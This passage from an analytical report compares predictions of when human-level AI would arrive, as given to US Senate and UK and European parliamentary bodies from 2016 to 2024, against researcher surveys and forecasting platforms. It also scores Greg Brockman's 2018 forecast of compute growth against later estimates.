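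*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) defined human-level AI as systems "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks". Bengio had once thought it plausible between a few decades and a century away, but now thought it plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. He made the same claim in several places that day, in different words each time. The table also includes his blog post, *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, and his spoken evidence from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), a second transcript with the same main title as the one from May.

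| Where Bengio made the claim | Earlier view | New view | Who held the new view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written statement, summary | Decades or even centuries | Within two decades, possibly a few years | Bengio and "other leading AI scientists" |
| Written statement, main text | A few decades to a century | A few years to a couple of decades | Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun |
| Blog post | Decades or even centuries | A few years or a couple of decades | Bengio, Hinton and LeCun |
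| Opening remarks | Decades or even centuries | A few years or decades | Many top researchers, including Bengio |
| Answer to Blumenthal | – | A few years or a couple of decades | Bengio |

The differences are small, but they matter for a fair verdict. "Even centuries" makes the revision sound larger than the one Bengio reported, since his own earlier range stopped at a century. The opening remarks, which the senators heard first, put no upper limit on the wait. "A few years or decades" would cover AGI in 2073, the year that follows from Marcus's remark in May.

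Bengio changed his mind because of systems such as ChatGPT. He wrote that the science behind them was not revolutionary, but he was surprised by how much more capable they became when developers combined known methods with very large amounts of data and computing power. He thought they had reached the milestone that the computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed in 1950, when it becomes hard to tell whether one is exchanging text with a person or a machine.

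This is a reasonable ground for moving a forecast earlier. If a leap of that size needed no new idea, human-level AI may need fewer new ideas than Bengio had supposed. It is a weaker ground for any particular date, because the surprise was ChatGPT's fluency with language, and Bengio thought the remaining gap lay elsewhere. He wrote that researchers had mostly worked out the principles behind intuitive intelligence but were still missing parts of reasoning. His own work led him to believe that the field could be close to a breakthrough on those parts. Researchers are often the best judges of how close their own work is to succeeding, but they are also the most likely to be too hopeful about it, and senators had no way to check Bengio's belief.

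He gave no percentage for any of this, and came closest when he wrote of a "significant probability" that superhuman AI was only a few years away. "Significant" could mean many things here. Someone worried about a catastrophe might use it for a 5% chance, while someone betting on the date would probably want 30% or more. He expected AI to surpass people soon after matching them, because digital systems can learn from many sources at once, copy themselves and last indefinitely. He wrote that ChatGPT had absorbed in a few months text that would take a person tens of thousands of lifetimes to read. The only figure he gave aloud was his calculation that the right regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100.

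He stressed the early end of the range mainly because, he argued, governments and scientists would not have enough time to prepare if human-level AI came within five years. That argument applies even if arrival within five years is unlikely, as long as one thinks the chance is too high to ignore. Brockman had taken a position close to this before the House in 2018.

### What Hinton and LeCun believed

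Bengio told the subcommittee in writing that he, Hinton and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, had all moved their forecasts to the same range. A forecast from all three carries more authority than a forecast from one. When he spoke, he left out the other two names and referred to "many top AI researchers, including myself", perhaps to save time. Senators who only listened therefore heard a vaguer and safer claim than those who read the statement.

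Another witness supported the part about Hinton. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, quoted Hinton telling the *New York Times* that he had once thought AGI was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, and no longer did. Russell gave Hinton's new estimate as 5 to 20 years. Bengio's range also ended at 20 years, but it started at "a few years". If that means three, Bengio's earliest date was two years before Hinton's.

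Bengio gave no quotation or reference for LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. By Bengio's own account, the three also held different views of the problem. Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known, while LeCun and Bengio thought reasoning was still missing. Someone who believes that an essential part has yet to be invented can accept "a couple of decades" and reject "a few years". Bengio could accept both because he thought a breakthrough might be near, but nothing in his statement indicates that LeCun thought so too.

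Bengio's wording makes the attribution harder to test. He wrote in the blog post that the three believed human-level AI "could be within a few years or a couple of decades". Someone who expected it in 20 years and thought three years absurd would agree with the second estimate but reject the first. LeCun testified for himself before the Senate Intelligence Committee that September, and his beliefs should be judged by his own words. Bengio's account is good evidence of what the Judiciary subcommittee was told, but it is not enough to count LeCun among those who thought AGI might be a few years away.

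### How Bengio's range compares with the forecasts

If "a few years" means three and "a couple of decades" means 20, Bengio's range runs from 2026 to 2043. Even the latest year is 16 years before the median of 2059 in the newest researcher survey then public. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Bengio's estimate was for AI that can do most cognitive tasks, whereas the survey asked about machines that can do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than humans.

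Comparing the range with the platforms means supplying probabilities, in the same two ways as for Brockman's ten to a hundred years. If each proportional step between 3 and 20 years was equally likely, the chance that AGI has arrived within t years is

F(t) = log(t / 3) / log(20 / 3)

and the median wait is √(3 × 20), or 7.7 years, which falls in 2031. If each single year was equally likely instead, the median wait is 11.5 years, which falls in 2035. The result depends on how many years are in "a few", so the table tries three values.

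| Range | Median, equal proportional steps | Median, equal years | Chance within five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 20 years | 2029 | 2034 | 40% or 17% |
| 3 to 20 years | 2031 | 2035 | 27% or 12% |
| 5 to 20 years (also Hinton's range, as reported by Russell) | 2033 | 2036 | none |

The last column gives the proportional reading first. Every median in the table is within five years of October 2031, the Metaculus median for the stricter question, and more than 20 years before the survey's median. Bengio did not cite Metaculus, and the exact match in the middle row results from the assumptions. Regardless of those assumptions, his estimate of when AGI was most likely to arrive was close to the Metaculus forecast and far from the typical researcher's.

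Bengio differed from other forecasters mainly over how late AGI might arrive. Samotsvety had given a 37% chance that AGI would arrive after 2050 or never, and the range given by the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament extended to 2100. Both groups expected AGI much sooner than the surveyed researchers did, but still thought it could well take more than a couple of decades. If Bengio meant 2043 as a firm limit, he was more confident than they were. He probably did not mean it that way, since he told Blumenthal that there was "a lot of uncertainty" and that research is impossible to predict.

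Bengio said that many leading researchers had revised their estimates, but the published evidence did not yet show this, since the survey available that July predated ChatGPT. The next survey, in October, found that researchers' estimates had moved closer to his, but its median of 2047 was still outside his range.

### Russell's evidence and Russell's own view

Russell defined AGI more strictly than Bengio did. He told the same subcommittee on the same afternoon that AGI meant machines that match or exceed human capabilities "in every relevant dimension", which excludes a system that excels at most cognitive tasks but fails at others. In his opening remarks, he said that many researchers saw AGI "on the horizon", but he gave no year.

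Russell's written statement included several estimates, all from other people. Besides Hinton's 5 to 20 years, he quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had told an interviewer that he would not be surprised if the field approached "something like AGI or AGI-like in the next decade". He also quoted an unnamed leading researcher, cited in an article by the investor Ian Hogarth, as saying that AGI was possible "from now onwards". He reported that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt that AGI was much closer than previously estimated.

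These statements are weaker than they look. Hassabis hedged three times in one sentence, saying that he would not be surprised if the field approached AGI or something like it. The anonymous researcher called it possible, which is compatible with a chance of one in a thousand. The researchers Russell had spoken to were presumably people he knew, and "much closer" could mean 2040 to someone who had previously thought 2100. Russell did not mention any survey, although the median in the one then available was decades later than anyone he quoted had suggested. A legislator could easily have concluded that the field as a whole expected AGI within 20 years.

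Russell's own opinion was more cautious than his selection. He doubted that more data and computing power alone would lead to AGI. He thought large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were probably one piece of the puzzle, but that nobody yet knew the shape of that piece or what else was needed. He gave four reasons. The models of mid-2023 had no memory beyond their input text. They passed each input through a fixed number of steps, so they could not deliberate before answering. They still made mistakes in adding long numbers, despite being trained on millions of worked sums. And many reports suggested that developers were running out of good training text.

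His larger example was LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from more than a billion light years away. People built it on hundreds of years of accumulated work, and he did not see even the beginning of an idea for how a language model could do something similar. He listed three breakthroughs still to come: a consistent internal model of the world, a way of learning that builds on itself, and the ability to plan and manage activity over long periods. He wrote that researchers already had core ideas for each, but that it was very difficult to predict when they would find the missing parts.

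Marcus had said much the same in May about planning, reasoning and methods not yet invented, and Bengio agreed that something essential was missing from reasoning. Three of the year's best-known academic witnesses therefore shared a diagnosis, but one estimated 50 years, another a few years to a couple of decades, and the third gave no date. They disagreed about how long the missing breakthroughs would take. Expertise in existing systems does not help very much in predicting this, because there is no trend to extrapolate as there is for computing power.

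Russell used a story from physics to argue against complacency. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, was asked whether people might release the energy of the atom in 25 or 30 years, and dismissed the idea as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about this in the next morning's newspaper, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction. Blumenthal repeated Rutherford's remark from the chair.

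It is a good argument against confident denials, such as the claim that AGI will "obviously" not arrive in five years. It can't show that AGI is near, because other forecasts in the history of technology, such as Herbert Simon's about chess, predicted advances too early. Russell drew a modest conclusion, writing that it is better to prepare now and find that there is time to spare than to prepare too late.

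Investment gave Russell a further reason to expect progress. He valued AGI at about $14 quadrillion, on the assumption that it could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living and so multiply the world's output roughly tenfold. A potential gain of that size attracts investment, and attracts more as the goal gets closer. Hogarth had counted $20 billion raised by eight organisations in the first three months of 2023 to build AGI. (At the hearing, Russell put the flow at roughly $10 billion a month, about 50% more than Hogarth's rate.) Russell also cited Hogarth's figure of a 100-million-fold increase since 2012 in the computing budgets of the largest projects. This money pays for more researchers and experiments, which is a reason to expect the missing ideas sooner. How much sooner depends on how hard they are to find, which Russell said nobody could predict.

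### "Perhaps just a couple of years away"

In his second round of questions, Blumenthal summed up what he thought the panel had told him. "Superhuman AI. I think all of you agree we're not decades away," he said, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. "We're perhaps just a couple of years away."

None of the three had said this. Bengio had given a range that reached at least a couple of decades, and Russell had given no date. Amodei had predicted that AI might help people carry out large-scale biological attacks in two to three years, but this warning about misuse did not depend on AI being superhuman. Blumenthal seems to have combined Amodei's two to three years with Bengio's written remark about a significant probability of superhuman AI in a few years, and to have dropped the probability. His version would put superhuman AI in about July 2025, earlier than the Metaculus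 median even for weakly general AI.

No witness had given the date in Blumenthal's summary, but none rejected it outright in their replies. Bengio began with "I completely agree", referring to the need for countermeasures, and then said that it could be a few years but could also be a couple of decades. Russell talked about research funding and safety and did not address the date. Amodei distinguished between the two risks, saying that the biological ones were likely in two to three years and that the risks from "truly autonomous models" were further off than that but "might not be a whole lot more".

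Amodei's remark is the nearest he came to an AGI timeline at the hearing. He returned to it when Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri asked about the supply of computer chips. Amodei said that moving chip production to the United States would take perhaps five to seven years, whereas the frightening applications were two to three years away and truly autonomous AI "maybe not much longer". The comparison implies he thought such AI might well arrive before the factories, which would mean before about 2028 to 2030. He was vaguer in his closing recommendations, placing the risk of AI that copies itself without permission at "some unspecified period" after the biological risks.

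Amodei did not call this AGI, and autonomy is a different property. A program that can earn money, rent computers and copy itself to them might still be worse than most people at most work, so no survey or forecasting platform question of the time closely matches the event he described. If he meant something like AGI, his implied date was somewhat earlier than the stricter Metaculus median and close to Musk's. He cited AutoGPT, a program that turned chatbots into agents able to act on the internet, as an early example of what was coming, but conceded that such systems were "not particularly effective" yet.

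Blumenthal attributed a very early date to three experts who were sitting in front of him, whereas Barbara Comstock was speaking for herself when she told the House in 2018 that AGI was decades away. If she erred, it was in being too certain of a late date. The two claims, made from the chair five years apart, were unsupported and at opposite ends of the range. In both cases the witnesses were less sure than the person questioning them.

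### Other proceedings that year

Several other proceedings in 2023 may also contain timeline claims. The House science committee held a hearing on AI in June. On 6 December, Bengio and Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst, were among those who gave statements to the Senate's AI Insight Forum on risk, one of a series of meetings that senators organised outside normal committee hearings. The comparison here is based on the May and July hearings, so it is not a count of how many people told Congress that AGI was near and how many said the opposite.

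## Claims made to the UK and European Parliaments, 2016 to 2023

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began taking evidence for an inquiry into robotics and AI on 24 May 2016, six months before the US Senate's first hearing on AI. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened by noting that Elon Musk had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", while others thought general AI was still decades away. Twelve witnesses appeared over two days. Six said that general AI, or the killer machines of science fiction, was a long way off, and only one gave any years.

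### The Commons hearing of May 2016

Nick Jennings, a computer scientist who spoke for a Royal Society working group on machine learning, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that general AI of the kind seen in films "is an extremely long way away" (*Oral evidence*, 2016). He called it an exceedingly difficult scientific and engineering challenge but did not give a number of years.

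Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked whether AI might get out of control, as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films, "even in the middle distance". Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, said that people were an awfully long way from that. Stephen Muggleton, representing the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said "Absolutely", and Buckingham added, "We all agree." Jennings then came closer to giving a date, saying that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime".

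If the youngest person in the room was 30, the lifetime in Jennings's claim ran to about 2070. He was talking about a weapons system that turns on people. AGI might never do that, so it could arrive in 2040 without proving him wrong. But he reasoned that nobody knew how to get from the technology of 2016 to anything like Skynet. That also applies to AGI, which suggests he thought AGI was at least several decades away.

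Stringer pressed the panel on whether it might happen in the more distant future. Philip Nelson, who chaired Research Councils UK, replied that the future was "notoriously difficult to predict", then immediately discussed the need for good regulation. His reply was the only doubt anyone on the panel expressed.

### The surveys reach the committee

The second panel that day consisted of Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre concerned with humanity's long-term prospects, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. Blackwood asked them how close people were to seeing intelligent general-purpose machines.

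Cotton-Barratt told the committee that it was extremely hard to be confident. He said that across several surveys, the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving within the 2020s. He warned that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but argued that they also know the technology better than outsiders.

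This was a fair summary. The medians for the four groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed ranged from 2040 to 2050, and the whole sample saw a 10% chance by 2022. He also told the committee in which direction the experts might be biased, something witnesses who cite surveys seldom do.

His figure for the 2020s was easy to misunderstand, however, and Blackwood immediately did so, telling Moyes that "the potential for artificial general intelligence in the 2020s is 10%". The surveyed researchers had given a 10% chance by early in the decade, so their chance for the whole decade was higher, roughly a quarter if the probability rose steadily between the survey's dates. Blackwood also left out the surveys and the word "may", presenting the researchers' opinion as a fact about AI. Moyes replied that he had no idea how general intelligence would develop, because it was not his area of expertise.

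Muggleton, a member of the first panel, had apparently answered Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a collection of respondents' remarks, includes one under his name that attributes the fear of AI largely to the sale of books and films.

Blackwood later asked Cotton-Barratt whether it was too early to study how to verify what a learning machine will do, or whether too few people were studying it. Cotton-Barratt thought it was mainly that too few people were. He said it would be too early for most technologies, because research becomes easier once there are working systems to examine. But he thought AI's effects could be so extreme that people ought to plan for powerful systems in advance. This argument does not depend on AGI being near. Jennings, who placed general AI in the distant future, agreed with part of it and wanted public discussion to start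 immediately.

### "Decades away" in the written evidence

In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an April 2016 submission, the philosopher Huw Price defined AGI as a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human being can. He wrote that its timing was hard to predict, partly because it might depend on an unknown number of new ideas. He then cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, saying that most researchers in it considered AGI more likely than not "well within this century".

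The survey supports Price, but its respondents were estimating when machines could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. That is an easier standard than his definition, which covered every intellectual task. Price treated the two as the same, and the dates for his definition would probably have been somewhat later.

Price added that AGI might be only "decades away". He took the phrase from a leading AI researcher quoted in *The Guardian*, who had used it to reassure people that AGI was not imminent. Price put "only" in front of it and argued that the government should start preparing.

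AAAI, the association that Muggleton represented, sent a joint response with the UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC), an expert panel of British computing researchers. They wrote that any danger from superintelligence was certainly a long way off, because "we are many decades away from super intelligent AI". They thought the greater danger was that the public would see a program win at Go and overestimate how much AI systems understood.

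Unlike most witnesses, AAAI and UKCRC gave a reason that people can examine. They argued that computer hardware had improved exponentially for 50 years without matching exponential growth in machine intelligence. This is a good argument against the view that faster chips alone lead to AGI. It is a weaker argument about dates, because there is no agreed scale for machine intelligence, and the neural networks that turned extra computing power into better results had become dominant only in the last few of those 50 years. Two years later, Brockman used the growth in computing power to argue before the US House that nobody could rule out AGI arriving early.

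They also saw a big jump between finding patterns in data and inventing new concepts. They gave the example of mathematics, where they thought the great discoveries had come from conceptual leaps and not from processing large quantities of data. Unlike the estimate of "many decades", this gave the committee a sign to watch for.

Four organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute, jointly submitted written evidence. According to a summary by the Oxford Martin School (2016), to which the institute belonged, they recommended that the government take a broad and global view of AI, support regulatory bodies and set up a standing body to bring together researchers, industry and ministries. The summary includes no date for AGI.

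### Osborne's "very distant prospect"

Blackwood asked a new panel her question about general-purpose machines on 28 June. Rose Luckin, who studied AI in education at University College London, said that "we are a long way from developing AI systems that have general intelligence". Paul Mason of Innovate UK, a government funding agency, said that some of what people saw in science fiction films was probably still a long way off. Michael Osborne, who taught machine learning at Oxford, called general-purpose AI "a very distant prospect", according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for that day.

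Osborne said that researchers had made recent progress mostly by finding narrow, well-defined tasks and collecting enough data for existing methods to learn them, with little help from fundamental advances in algorithms. Translation, for example, had long seemed too complex to automate, until researchers gathered enormous quantities of human-translated text.

Bill Foster drew the opposite conclusion from much the same fact in the US House in 2018, when he expected faster computers to bring a huge leap without new ideas. The disagreement is over whether more data and computing power will be enough to produce general intelligence or whether it needs a new invention. Osborne's "very distant" assumes that it needs an invention. That was a reasonable guess in 2016, but the success of machine translation was some evidence against it, because translation had also seemed to need deeper understanding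 than machines had.

Osborne thought that large effects on employment could come before general AI. Angus Knowles-Cutler of the consultancy Deloitte told the committee that his work with Osborne and the economist Carl Benedikt Frey suggested about 35% of UK jobs could be automated within 10 to 20 years. Osborne pointed out that a machine can eliminate a job without doing everything the worker did. Word processors, for example, replaced typing pools although they could not make coffee or chat with colleagues.

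### How the 2016 claims compare with the survey

Müller and Bostrom's survey was the closest forecast available to all these witnesses. The table gives the survey's probability for the date each claim implies, interpolated linearly between the survey's 10%, 50% and 90% years.

| Claim | Implied date | Survey's chance of human-level AI by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blackwood: a 10% potential in the 2020s | End of 2029 | About 26% |
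| Price: "decades away", read as at least 20 years | 2036 | About 41% |
| Cotton-Barratt: even odds between 2040 and 2050 | 2040 to 2050 | 50% to 61% |
| Jennings: not in the lifetime of anyone present, read as applying to AGI | About 2070 | About 84% |

On this reading, Jennings's claim differs greatly from the survey. Even if he meant only that machines would not rise up, he was ruling out one consequence of a technology that researchers thought would very probably exist by then. Luckin's "long way" and Osborne's "very distant" are too vague to include in the table. If both meant 25 years or more, they agreed with the survey's median.

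AAAI and UKCRC were writing about superintelligence, which Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected less than 30 years after human-level AI, or before about 2070 if human-level AI came in 2040. AAAI and UKCRC's "many decades" fits that estimate well. It also fits Oren Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows, few of whom expected superintelligence within 25 years, but neither source is enough to support "certainly".

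### What the committee reported

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016, the same day that the White House declared general AI to be "at least decades" away. The committee was less definite, writing that general AI did not yet exist and that there was "continuing debate" about when people might achieve it and whether it was possible. It then quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake.

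This described expert opinion more accurately than the White House's consensus did, but it was less useful because a reader could not tell whether the debate was between 2030 and 2050 or between 2050 and never. The committee had better information. In a footnote to the same passage, it cited the seventh paragraph of Price's submission, where he defines AGI, and he refers to the survey in the eighth. Cotton-Barratt had also given the members a range of years in person.

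The committee accepted much of the advice of those who took AGI most seriously. Price had asked for a standing body to monitor AI's long-term future, and the Future of Humanity Institute had made a similar request. The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The commission was to study the effects of "recent and potential developments", without the explicit long-term focus Price had wanted. None of the committee's eight conclusions and recommendations mentions general AI.

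### The European Parliament changes a sentence

The European Parliament made its claim in a recital, a clause that gives the background to a resolution. On 31 May 2016, a week after Cotton-Barratt testified in London, Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, produced a draft report on civil law rules for robotics. Delvaux wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades", and that if people did not prepare, this might threaten humanity's control over its own creation and perhaps the survival of the species.

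Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 with a different recital. The new recital still mentioned the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity, but now only "in the long-term", and it omitted the warning about control and survival.

The adopted text does not explain the change. New survey results probably did not prompt it, because the next large surveys of researchers, by Grace and colleagues and by Walsh, came out only in May and June 2017. Etzioni's poll would have supported a later date, but the resolution cites no survey. The members removed the warning along with the date, so they probably wanted a less alarming sentence and had not made a new forecast.

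The draft's wording was better supported than it may have looked. If "a few decades" means three, the date is 2046, six years after Müller and Bostrom's median for human-level AI. Their respondents thought superintelligence might take up to another 30 years, so most would not have predicted it by 2046, but the draft called it only a possibility. The new wording, "in the long-term", was safer because nobody could prove it wrong. It would fit AI surpassing people in 2035, 2090 or 2200 equally well, so other institutions could no longer tell from it how soon they might need to prepare.

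### The Lords committee of 2017 and 2018

The House of Lords set up a committee on AI in June 2017. It heard 57 witnesses and received 223 written submissions. By then, Grace and colleagues and Walsh had both just published newer forecasts, with medians of 2061.

*AI in the UK* (2018), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, defined AGI as a machine able to think, or convincingly simulate, "all of the intellectual capacities of a human being". It said that narrow AI had seen a great deal of progress but that there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI, and gave this as a reason to focus mainly on narrow AI. Its summary called the real opportunities and risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines or a world without work.

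The members cited only the written evidence of Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, for the claim about progress, and they mentioned no survey in the passage. "Little to no progress" describes the past, so it is only an indirect claim about timing. It suggests a long wait if progress continues at the same rate, or if advances in narrow AI contribute nothing to AGI. Surveyed researchers evidently did not believe both of those things, because they gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 in one survey and by 2035 in the other.

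The committee had contact with people who saw the matter differently. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Lords AI committee written evidence* came from Simon Beard, with help from several colleagues, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Price was academic director, sent its own submission. Eight members had also visited DeepMind, one of the few organisations trying to build AGI, in September 2017. According to their note of the visit, the company's objectives included building the world's first general-purpose learning machine, one "that can adapt to any task". The note does not record anyone asking when DeepMind expected to succeed, or any forecast from the company. Members of the Commons committee had met DeepMind's founders in June 2016, and their published note contains no date for AGI either.

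Unusually, the Lords report also looks back at earlier timeline claims. In the 1960s some AI experts predicted that researchers would solve machine intelligence "within a generation". In 1973 James Lighthill, a mathematician reviewing the field for a government research council, doubted that general-purpose AI would be possible in the twentieth century, if at all. An appendix on the history of British AI policy calls his assessments "arguably prescient".

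Lighthill was right about the twentieth century, but that is little evidence about the twenty-first, and "if at all" remains unresolved. The appendix goes further and states, without a source, that many in the field still did not consider a general-purpose system a feasible goal. This may have been true of what researchers could attempt in 2018, but as a statement about whether AGI would ever be possible, it would conflict with both surveys published in 2017.

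In a footnote, the committee also cited Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, who had argued that some histories exaggerate the hype of the 1960s and that many computer scientists of the time made far more moderate predictions. People often dismiss early dates for AGI because of past overconfidence, but on Muehlhauser's account this is a weaker reason than they assume.

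### Osborne returns to the Commons

On 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI. Osborne was again a witness, this time with Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford. Stringer, still a member, asked Osborne which way AI would go and whether people should be frightened of it.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records Osborne's reply that "predicting the future is a mug's game." He predicted only that rapid change would continue for some time. He also told the committee that leading forecasters had not predicted AI perfectly, and that the technology had repeatedly and vastly exceeded reasonable expectations.

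If forecasters had repeatedly expected advances later than they came, that was a reason to expect AGI earlier than they forecast. Osborne did not draw this conclusion, and a few minutes later he said that AI was "very far from human-level intelligence". His example was that ChatGPT had failed to work out how to join two pieces of paper using only a pair of scissors and a sticking plaster. Almost any child would think of using the plaster.

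The remark resembles what he had said in 2016, but "a very distant prospect" is about time, while "very far from human-level intelligence" is about how much AI could not yet do. A large gap can close quickly if progress is fast, and Osborne had just said that it was. The paper puzzle was good evidence that ChatGPT did not understand everyday objects as people do, but it could not show how long developers would need to fix the problem.

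Forecasts available that month varied widely. The latest survey of AI researchers had a median of 2059, and Metaculus's median for its stricter question had been 2040 in October. Either date was distant enough to fit "very far", even if the phrase is read as a claim about time. Samotsvety's forecasters published new estimates that month, which gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030.

Stringer also asked whether recent progress had made the Turing test obsolete. Cohen thought it was still a decent test but might need refining, because an expert might be able to tell a machine from a person when others could not. Samotsvety had just added a similar requirement to its definition of AGI. Osborne said that the programs that had passed so far had mostly done so by imitating a child or someone writing in a second language. Six months later, Bengio told the US Senate that AI had reached Turing's milestone.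 GPT-4 had come out in the meantime, but disagreement over whether machines had passed the field's best-known test suggests that it may be hard to agree that AGI has arrived.

Cohen said that ChatGPT was "a long way from being able to imitate humans extremely well". He gave no date for a machine that could, but said that the economy might grow "unfathomably" once one existed. Stephen Metcalfe, one of the members, said that he had started a parliamentary group on AI in 2016 because people worried about machines replacing workers, and that six or seven years later he had "not really seen any impact".

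Both witnesses on this opening panel thought that AI was still far from matching people, but neither estimated how long that would take. The front page of another *Oral evidence* transcript (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, 2023) lists witnesses from Google, BT and Microsoft on 22 February, followed by the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Nigel Shadbolt. These later witnesses may have made timeline claims.

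### The Lords and large language models

Disagreement was much wider at the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models that autumn. One witness said that some distinguished colleagues thought people might have "as little as five years" to work out what to do about superintelligent AI, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The witness did not think that language models led directly to such a system, but called them a piece of the puzzle, an image Russell had used in the US Senate in July. The witness said that the models could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, but that many research groups were making rapid progress on this.

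The witness was reporting the shortest time that colleagues thought possible, which was five years from the autumn of 2023, or autumn 2028. As a minimum, this was close to the forecasts. In the latest survey then available, researchers gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2029, and a few months earlier Metaculus's median for its stricter question had been October 2031. Reading five years as the colleagues' best guess would make their views seem more extreme than they were.

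In a second UK Parliament transcript, another witness rejected the premise of the question, saying there is "no form of universal intelligence that can ever dominate" because human intelligence is only one form among others. The witness said that early researchers had tried and failed to reproduce intelligence through logic and grammar, and that machine learning succeeded by using data, often from people, to reconstruct human thinking.

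The word "ever" makes this the most sweeping claim that either Parliament heard. It is a serious objection to the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines will pass humans. It is a weaker objection to AGI as most people define it, because a machine could match people across a wide range of tasks without having universal intelligence, and researchers can test it one task at a time. The witness could be right that no intelligence is best at everything, and machines could still do most paid work within a decade.

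Other sessions focused on regulation. On 17 October, for example, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard from AI policy specialists at the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the trade body techUK (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). AGI's arrival date made little difference to many of the rules under discussion. The UK government made the same point in a paper on AI in 2030, written for policymakers and not as evidence to Parliament. It noted that debate had intensified over "whether or when" AGI might arrive, and argued that AI could be disruptive or dangerous without being AGI.

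The Lords committee published its conclusions in February 2024. Its members thought it almost certain that AI would not threaten human existence within three years, and highly likely that it would not do so within a decade. These forecasts concern catastrophe, so they do not rule out AGI arriving harmlessly before 2034. They give degrees of confidence for specific periods, which neither the Commons committee in 2016 nor the European Parliament in 2017 had done. Peers debated the conclusions that November, in proceedings published as the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). The minister said of true AGI, "We are not there yet," and promised binding requirements for the companies building the most advanced models.

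## Short-range predictions that can already be scored

Most of the AGI dates that legislators heard still lie in the future, but some of the same witnesses also made shorter-range predictions. In 2018, Greg Brockman gave the US House a prediction of how fast the computing power behind AI would grow until 2023. In 2023, Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio warned of misuse within one to three years. Forecasters and surveyed researchers predicted when machines would pass particular tests. Enough of these deadlines have passed to compare the predictions with events.

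### Brockman's prediction in numbers

The record of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology hearing contains an unusually exact forecast. Brockman said that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, and that "we expect this to continue for the next five years". He was speaking on 26 June 2018, so the forecast ran to June 2023. Five years is 60 months, which gives

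60 / 3.5 ≈ 17.1 doublings, and 2^17.1 ≈ 145,000

He illustrated the growth with a phone battery. If a battery that lasts a day improved as much as AI computing had since 2012, it would last 800 years, and five years later it would last 100 million years. Eight hundred years is about 292,000 days, which matches the 300,000-fold increase he had reported. The rise to 100 million years is a further 125,000-fold increase, close to the 145,000 calculated above, so he evidently meant that the full rate would continue.

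Brockman's forecast was much weaker in his written statement than in his spoken testimony. He gave the same doubling time and expected the trend to continue, but for the next five years he predicted only "substantial increases in compute each year".

The doubling time came from *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a study by his own company, OpenAI. The study was even more cautious than his expectation that the trend would continue for five more years. It warned against being confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but added that past trends could not show how long it would last. OpenAI now gives the doubling time as 3.4 months, which would raise the five-year forecast to about 205,000-fold.

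### What happened by June 2023

The largest known training run at the time of the hearing was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system DeepMind had published in 2017. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists it and the related system AlphaGo Master as the first trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure training. The next system of similar size did not appear until 2020.

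*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts AlphaGo Zero's compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If that figure had grown 145,000-fold by mid-2023, the largest run at that time would have used about 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The largest training run with a published estimate by then was GPT-4's, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that it used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 130 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Growth therefore fell short of Brockman's forecast by a factor of about 1,100. Compute doubled seven times, or once every eight and a half months, instead of 17 times.

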